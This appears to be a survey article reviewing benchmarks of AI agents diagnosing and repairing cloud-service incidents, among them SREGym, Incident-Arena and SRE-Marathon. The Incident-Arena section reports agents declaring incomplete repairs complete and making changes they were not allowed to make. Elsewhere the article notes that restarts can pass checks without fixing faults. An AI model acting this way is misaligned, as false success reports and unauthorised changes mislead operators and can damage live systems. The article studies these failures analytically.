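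Scores on ITBench-AA have risen since the launch. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%, about 10 points above GPT-5.5. Step 5 Preview is second with 55.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is third with 52.5%, more than 22 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The newer results also show that the two rankings differ. On version 4.3.2 of the general index, GPT-5.6 Sol has 47 points in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, while Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 53. That version combines ten tests, and ITBench-AA is not one of them. On ITBench-AA, Sol is first and Astra is not in the top three, so it scored at most 52.5%. A difference of about 4 points could be chance with so few incidents, but Astra's clear lead on the general index has not given it a lead in diagnosis. (Index scores from different versions cannot be compared: in July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well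 below Fable 5* reported 59 for Sol.)

Models therefore seem to get better at diagnosis as their general ability improves from one generation to the next, but the index is a poor guide for choosing among the best current models. This is partly because the best models differ little in general ability, which leaves more room for chance and particular strengths to affect their diagnosis scores. The improvement in diagnosis may also be somewhat smaller than it looks, because 40 of the 59 incidents are public and newer models may have seen them in training. Separate scores for the 19 private incidents would show whether this matters.

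Jha et al. reported in *ITBench*, the benchmark on which ITBench-AA is based, that agents resolved 11.4% of the SRE scenarios. The benchmark's 102 scenarios also covered security and cost management. This older figure can't be used to measure the progress because it counts resolved incidents, while ITBench-AA scores agents on naming an incident's causes.

### Reasoning models on five incidents

Another way to look for transfer is to compare models that reason with models that don't. *Executable Ground Truth* (Dhatri C and Yashwanth, 2026) introduced TraceRoot, which contains five incidents in systems made of small services. The agent reads the logs, finds the faulty source file and edits it. A program then checks the repair by reproducing the original problem from end to end, so no language model has to judge the answer. Three reasoning models repaired all five incidents, and three models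 without reasoning repaired one each.

We would expect this result if skill at reasoning carries over to diagnosis, but five incidents establish very little. A model that can repair 70% of such incidents would repair all five about 17% of the time. The 95% interval for a single model's true success rate runs from about 48% to 100% if it repaired all five, and from about 1% to 72% if it repaired one, so the two intervals overlap. Having three models in each group only partly helps, because they all attempted the same five incidents. If those incidents happened to suit reasoning models, all three reasoning models would benefit.

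The models without reasoning failed mainly because they never finished. They may have been unable to find the fault, or may have found it and kept investigating. The task also involved repairing source code, which is more like ordinary programming than finding a full disk in gigabytes of telemetry is. TraceRoot is therefore better evidence that reasoning helps an agent complete a debugging task than that it helps with diagnosis in general.

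### Knowledge of the job

Strong models could do poorly at diagnosis because they don't know enough about cloud systems. Results from Rootly, which sells software for managing incidents, make this unlikely as a general explanation. In Rootly's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the company reports these scores on its own benchmark, SRE-skills-bench:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.6% |
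| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% |

Rootly AI Labs' *SRE-skills-bench* consists of questions about cloud configurations, code that describes infrastructure, and which proposed change a piece of code belongs to. The model does not have to investigate anything. The benchmark's open repository compares it to SWE-bench, but SWE-bench requires an agent to produce a working repair. Opus 4.6 has a self-reported score of 34.9% on OpenRCA, where it has to find the relevant evidence itself. It can evidently answer many questions about how such systems work, but that is not enough to diagnose their failures reliably.

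These are a vendor's own results, but others can check part of them because Rootly has published its method and half of the questions. It keeps the other half private so that models cannot train on them. Some subjects have few questions. On the security of Amazon's S3 storage, Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 75.7%, which would fit a set of only 37 questions, with 34 right answers for Opus and 28 for Sonnet.

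Rootly also has a private test in which agents investigate real incidents from its platform. On this test, Sonnet 4.6 found root causes about as well as Opus 4.6, despite scoring 4 points lower on the questions. The company suggests that the newer Claude models do well because they reason little while collecting data and more when forming a diagnosis. Rootly gives no figures for this test, which supports a product it is developing, so the result is only a hint that the ranking on questions may not carry over to investigations.

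Knowledge of one particular system greatly improved GPT-5.2's diagnoses in Gopal and Krishnan's experiment, but general questions about Kubernetes or cloud storage cannot test for that knowledge.

### Reading the measurements

An agent also has to understand the data it finds. Xie, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *ARFBench*, tested this with 750 multiple-choice questions about 142 time series, which are measurements recorded over time. The data comes from 63 incidents at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software and employs most of the researchers. The questions have three levels:

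1. Whether a series contains an anomaly, meaning a significant departure from its normal behaviour.
2. What the anomaly is like, including its type, its size, when it starts and ends, and which of several measurements show it.
3. Whether anomalies in two series are related, and whether one comes before the other.

A language model wrote the questions using the engineers' chat messages and the graphs from each incident. People then checked the answers against the incident records. The models under test received the data and a short description of what it measured, but not the chat messages.

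GPT-5 did best among existing models, with 62.7% of its answers correct. That is at least 17 points better than guessing or always giving the most common answer to each kind of question. But more than a third of its answers were wrong, even though the series came from graphs that the engineers had chosen to share while investigating, so the model did not have to find them among thousands of others.

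The amount of data remained a problem. The series average about 38,000 data points each, and some contain many separate measurements, such as one for every machine in a group. They can be too long for a model to read at once as text, and a graph with that many lines is hard to read. A single measurement can also look normal on its own but abnormal next to the rest of its group. Models that could look at graphs generally did better than models that read only text.

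Xie and colleagues also connected a model built for time series to one that reads images and text. After further training on a small set of real and artificial examples, the combination did about as well as the frontier models. This suggests that part of the difficulty is in how models take in measurements, and more training in general reasoning might not fix that. It is less clear how much the newest models would improve on GPT-5, which came out in 2025.

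In the study, people and models made different mistakes. The score rises to 87.2% if a question counts as solved when either the model or a human expert answered it correctly. Reaching that score in practice would require knowing which of the two to believe on each question. That would be much easier if the model could reliably identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

### Stopping, checking and scoring

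In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) used MAST, a list of 14 failure types, to classify the mistakes in 310 trajectories of agents investigating ITBench's SRE incidents. The agents were built with Codex and ran on three models. The researchers also compared failed runs with successful ones, a comparison Kim and colleagues had not made for OpenRCA.

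| Model | Trajectories | Average recall | Failure types per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Some common mistakes turned out to be harmless. For example, more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. Engineers also check the same metric several times to see whether a service is recovering, so repetition alone is a poor reason to stop an agent.

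Stopping at the wrong time was a more serious problem. Kimi K2 often quit just before it would have found the cause, or looped without recognizing that it was done. In about a quarter of its failed runs it strayed from the task, in many cases because a tool returned a small error and the agent started debugging its own scripts instead of the incident. A fixed limit on turns would end the loops but would not help the runs that stopped too soon.

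GPT-OSS-120B lost earlier parts of its conversation in 24% of its runs, compared with 7% for Kimi K2 and none for Gemini 3 Flash. It could then lose track of which alerts it was supposed to explain. In 94% of its runs, it also took an action that did not match its reasoning, such as describing a sensible next step and then running an unrelated command. Gemini's rate was 31%.

Gemini's main weakness was accepting a diagnosis without checking it properly, which was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call poor checking the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but they also list it among the mistakes agents can recover from. Both can be true if it appears in many successful runs and in even more failed ones. The comparison does not prove that poor checking caused the failures, since an agent facing a harder incident may have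 less evidence to check against. Sebin and colleagues still recommend that a separate program require evidence, such as a cleared alert, before the agent can finish. Alerts cannot clear in a recorded snapshot, so for those incidents the evidence would have to come from the data.

Gemini 3 Flash's recall of 75.5% is far higher than any score on ITBench-AA, but much of the difference could come from the scoring. Recall gives partial credit for finding some of the causes and does not penalize naming wrong components. The agents could name at most three to five components. If every incident had one cause and the agent always named three components, a recall of 75.5% would become a score of about 25% under ITBench-AA's rule, or about 15% if it always named five.

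## Diagnosing and repairing running systems

An agent investigating a running service can also change it. Suppose an agent restarts the checkout service of the online shop whose order database has a full disk. The restart clears the waiting requests, which were evidence that checkout depended on something slow, and it may interrupt customers who are paying. If the agent instead frees disk space and checkout recovers, it has tested its diagnosis in a way that a recorded snapshot does not allow.

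The agent also has to decide when its repair, or mitigation, has worked. This requires it to judge its own work, so a live incident tests self-monitoring as well as the diagnosis of an outside system.

### Ninety problems in live applications

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, gave agents 90 problems in live applications, such as a hotel booking site and a social network. Each problem runs as follows:

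1. A program starts the application with simulated user traffic and injects one or more faults, such as a wrong network port.
2. The agent reads metrics, logs and traces, and can run commands that change the system.
3. The agent submits a written diagnosis. A language model answers nine yes-or-no questions about where the diagnosis places the fault, what it says went wrong and how far it says the effects reached. A diagnosis passes with seven favourable answers.
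4. Without learning whether its diagnosis passed, the agent continues until it reports that the repair is finished. A program then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

The language model's verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sample diagnoses. The researchers ran every problem three times with background noise and three times without it. They created the noise by starting two random disturbances, such as a crash in an unrelated program, every five minutes. Each ended by itself after two minutes. Each cell shows the success rate without noise, then with noise. Stratus is an agent built for operations work.

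| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Noise lowered diagnostic accuracy for every pair of agent and model, by 10 or 11 points for three of them. The 2-point drop for Stratus with Kimi K2.5 could be due to chance. Repair rates hardly changed, except for a 17-point drop for Stratus with Sonnet, which often ran out of time when there was noise.

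The agents tended to accept the first plausible abnormality as the cause. In one problem, the frontend of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Stratus found that another service had a low memory limit and attributed the failure to that, but raising the limit did not fix the shop. Claude Code attributed the failure to the tracing system. Neither agent inspected the frontend in any run.

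More evidence does not always correct this mistake. In another problem, a service crashed because its database had an invalid password. One agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password as a possible cause, but still blamed a lack of memory. InfoQ's *Report Finds LLMs Not Yet Ready to Replace SREs in Incident Management* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 similarly tended to pursue a single explanation in an earlier test by the database company ClickHouse.

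### How a repair can succeed after a wrong diagnosis

Without noise, 16% (Codex) to 32% (Stratus with Kimi K2.5) of successful repairs followed a failed diagnosis. In some of these cases, Clark and colleagues saw the agent recognize a familiar symptom and apply the usual remedy without understanding the cause. In others, the agent noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again.

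Stratus can undo a failed repair before trying another. With Sonnet and no noise, it averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Repeated attempts can often restore a service even when the agent has little insight into the fault. For example, if each attempt has a one in four chance of working, four independent attempts will restore the service about 68% of the time, provided that failed attempts do no harm and the agent can tell when one has worked.

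One of SREGym's problems, a retry storm in the hotel booking site, shows why a restart can be so effective. The researchers set calls between services to time out after 50 milliseconds and to retry up to 30 times. They sent the site 3,000 requests per second and then briefly overloaded its processors. Calls timed out, and the retries kept the site overloaded after the processors were free again. If one call in each request timed out on every attempt, 3,000 calls per second would become 93,000 attempts per second. Engineers call a failure metastable when it outlasts its trigger.

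In an incident like this, the agent first sees slow requests and no crash. On the metastable problems, agents usually followed the traces to the faulty application setting, such as the retry policy. They almost never found the other half of the cause, a limit on processor time or memory that left the system without spare capacity, because the limit produces no error message. No agent explained how the two interacted. Some repairs still succeeded because the agent corrected the setting and restarted the affected services, which cleared the accumulated traffic.

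A wrong diagnosis can also prevent such a repair. In one run, the cause was a setting that forced programs to clear unused memory too often. The agent concluded that a network rule was delaying requests, tried to remove that rule, which didn't exist, and never restarted the programs.

Across all the pairs, with and without noise, repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that diagnosis guides repair. It probably does, but part of the difference must arise because some problems are easier both to diagnose and to repair.

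Whether a repair counts as successful also depends on how it is checked. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that only restarts services could clear the alert in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the fault.

### Compound and hardware failures

SREGym includes 34 problems from older benchmarks and 13 with new kinds of failure, such as metastable failures and faulty hardware. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the failure in 60.8% of runs on the older problems and 28.2% of runs on the new ones. The corresponding rates were 63.7% and 17.9% for Stratus with Sonnet, and 57.8% and 15.4% for Codex.

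Thirteen problems is a small sample, however. Claude Code did better on them with noise (48.7%) than without it, more likely by chance than because noise helped. The drop for all three agents is better evidence than any single percentage.

When several faults occurred together, the agents tended to find one and treat it as the whole explanation. They did not identify a faulty disk at all. The disk returned occasional read errors, which crashed the databases that used it. In nine runs without noise, three for each of Stratus, Claude Code and Codex, no diagnosis scored above 0.22, and passing required 0.78. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application, and none suggested that the hardware might be defective.

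### Knowing when the repair has worked

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) found in *Incident-Arena* that agents using newer models can fail even after they take the right action. They built 20 tasks on two real business applications (an online shop platform and an accounting and management system) and on their own imitation of the chat service Slack. Ten models worked on the tasks at different reasoning settings, in 3,000 runs of up to an hour each.

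After the agent reports that it has finished, two sets of automatic checks run. The first measures speed and errors for three minutes while user traffic continues. The second restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the data is intact and that the agent changed only what it was allowed to.

The headline result for the best configuration is 64.3%, but the task-by-task results for GPT-6 Astra, the leading model, show 36 passes in 60 runs (60%) at its best setting. Excluding four failed runs would give the higher figure. Across all settings, Astra passed 59% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, but with only 20 tasks, the 95% intervals overlap widely (43% to 74% and 39% to 69%).

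Fu and colleagues summarize the failures as errors in diagnosis, incomplete repairs and unsafe regressions, meaning repairs that damage something else. Their detailed count uses different categories because they did not grade diagnoses. A failed run can appear in more than one row.

| What went wrong | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| The fault or the damage it had done was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
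| The agent reported success while the service was still performing badly | 756 |
| The agent changed something it was not allowed to change | 448 |
| The agent never reported that it had finished | 317 |

The classification covers 1,948 failures, but the results of the automatic checks imply a total of 1,861, so small differences between rows mean little. The closest figure to a count of wrong diagnoses comes from the cases where the agent made a forbidden change. In 261 of the 439 such cases with a detailed record, the agent had changed a part of the system other than the one with the fault.

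The agent often failed to notice that its repair was incomplete. On the twelve tasks with more than one fault, it carried out only part of the reference solution in 595 runs. Only 15 of these runs passed, but the agent declared the repair complete in 549 of the 595.

In another 1,638 runs across all tasks, the agent took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of them passed. Of the 672 that failed, 340 failed only because the service had not recovered. For example, a backlog might still have been draining, or the fault might have left duplicate records that also needed cleaning up. Another 329 failed a safety check. In 145 of those, the agent had moved a maintenance window to a time that was still unsafe.

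On 11 of 12 tasks, agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than agents that took five minutes or more. Fu and colleagues recommend verifying the repair under load and then leaving it alone. But a service that recovers quickly also lets the agent finish quickly, so the comparison does not prove that continuing to work caused the failures.

In a separate experiment, an outside program restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, each time after a test passed in the moment before the fault returned. Unlike Kaddour and colleagues' overconfident judges, which could not run tests on the patches they reviewed, these agents could test their repairs, but a single successful test misled them.

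More reasoning helped little, if at all. For eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the combined pass rate was 39.2% at the lowest setting and 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per run more than doubled. The 95% interval for the gain in pass rate runs from −4.8 to +13.8 points.

Incident-Arena has no human baseline, but Fu and colleagues cite one from *DBA-Bench*, a benchmark of database failures. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of those failures, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

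### Incidents that keep arriving

In SREGym and Incident-Arena, the agent handles one incident and then stops. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead put agents in charge of an application while about 60 faults arrived over an hour, followed by 30 minutes without new ones. Some faults came from code or configuration changes that looked reasonable and passed basic checks. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the researchers removed it, and about six were active at a time. The agent started work every two minutes, with access to all earlier alerts and its own saved notes.

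For each fault, let a, b and c equal 1 if the agent linked the fault's alerts to an incident, located the cause and repaired it, and 0 otherwise. The credit is

(a + ab + abc) / 3

The final score is the average credit times 100, and attempting a forbidden operation halves it. An agent that grouped the alerts for every fault and did nothing else would score 33.3.

| Method | Model | Alerts linked | Cause located | Repaired | Score |
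|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Scripted rules | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

Keep-agent groups alerts with fixed rules and calls a language model once per round to choose causes and repairs. ReAct lets the model choose each step. Scripted rules that use no language model outscored every other method except Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5. Tian and colleagues tested only two inexpensive models, so the scores do not show what the strongest models could do.

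In one of the few complete successes, a service in an online shop received a bad software version at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent grouped the alerts, identified the cause and returned the service to its previous version at minute 65. The service had recovered by minute 70, two minutes before the researchers would have removed the fault. In a similar incident, Claude Code found the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that did not help and a third change that the system's safety rules blocked. It reached the right repair only two minutes before the researchers removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

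Repair rates were low partly because each fault lasted only a short time. ReAct repaired half of the faults when it faced only five, all of which lasted until the end of the run, and 18% when it faced ten. Those runs also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of workload.

Some agents may have made the service worse. Tian and colleagues compared the number of failed or slow requests in each run with a baseline in which nobody intervened. The number ranged from 77% to 150% of the baseline. Much of that range could be ordinary variation, though, because the baseline is a single recording, and a method called OpsMem reached 124% with Kimi K2.5 after only five actions in three runs.

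### Responding or preventing

SRE-Marathon comes closest to testing whether agents can anticipate faults, because they work continuously, can read the deployed code and get no notice of a fault. But the faulty change is already running before an agent can inspect it. The agent also earns credit only if it links the fault to an alert, so it would score nothing for finding and reversing a bad change before any alert. The typical detection times of about two and a half to six minutes after a fault began therefore measure how fast agents respond.

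In SREGym's "proactive" mode, which Clark and colleagues describe in a shorter paper on the benchmark, the agent has to detect a failure that has already begun. Incident-Arena tests repairs after the fact. None of the three benchmarks shows whether agents can prevent an outage.

### How injected faults differ from real incidents

Some older benchmarks create symptoms instead of faults. If a testing tool drops network traffic, for example, the only real repair is to stop the tool. Clark and colleagues inject defects that an agent can correct, such as a misspelled software name in a configuration file, and hide the program that injects them.

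Even realistic test faults are selected in ways that real faults are not. Tian and colleagues accepted a code or configuration fault only if it caused a minimum rate of errors or a restart, which excludes faults that cause harm without either. They based the mix of faults on one provider's serious incidents in 2020 and 2021. They also deliberately kept about six faults active at once, more than in a normal hour of operation.

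The test systems are small too. The largest application in SREGym has 40 services, whereas companies such as Uber and Netflix commonly run thousands. In a larger system, an agent has more possible causes to rule out, and a repair has more ways to affect something else. SREGym's disturbances are also brief, so they do not cover problems such as a resource that runs out over several days.

### Evidence from companies' own systems

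Meta reports in *Diviner* (2026) that its agent of that name has assisted with several thousand incidents at the company, several hundred of them severe. It identified the exact root cause in 45% of the cases that Meta scored and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. In the teams that adopted it, incidents handled with its help took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation.

Meta runs the services itself and is not selling the product, but it is still evaluating its own tool. The shorter times are associated with use of the agent, which may not have caused them. If engineers used the agent more often on familiar incidents, for example, those incidents might have been shorter anyway.

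Huang and colleagues also tested OpsHarness on production data from an unnamed company. Its first answer was correct in 74% of cases on average, compared with 24% for the same agents and models without it. In one real incident, it gave the engineer on call three possible causes. The first two were wrong, and the third, a fault in copying data between databases, was right. OpsHarness then added the engineer's confirmation to its information about the system.

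Claims about production use need careful reading because a language model may be only the newest part of an older system. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives the example of RCACopilot, whose data-collection tools had been in production longer than the language model that predicts causes.

Engineers also seem to trust diagnoses more than repairs. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a Kubernetes incident assistant developed with an industrial partner. The partner's engineers relied on its diagnoses but consistently questioned the fixes it recommended.
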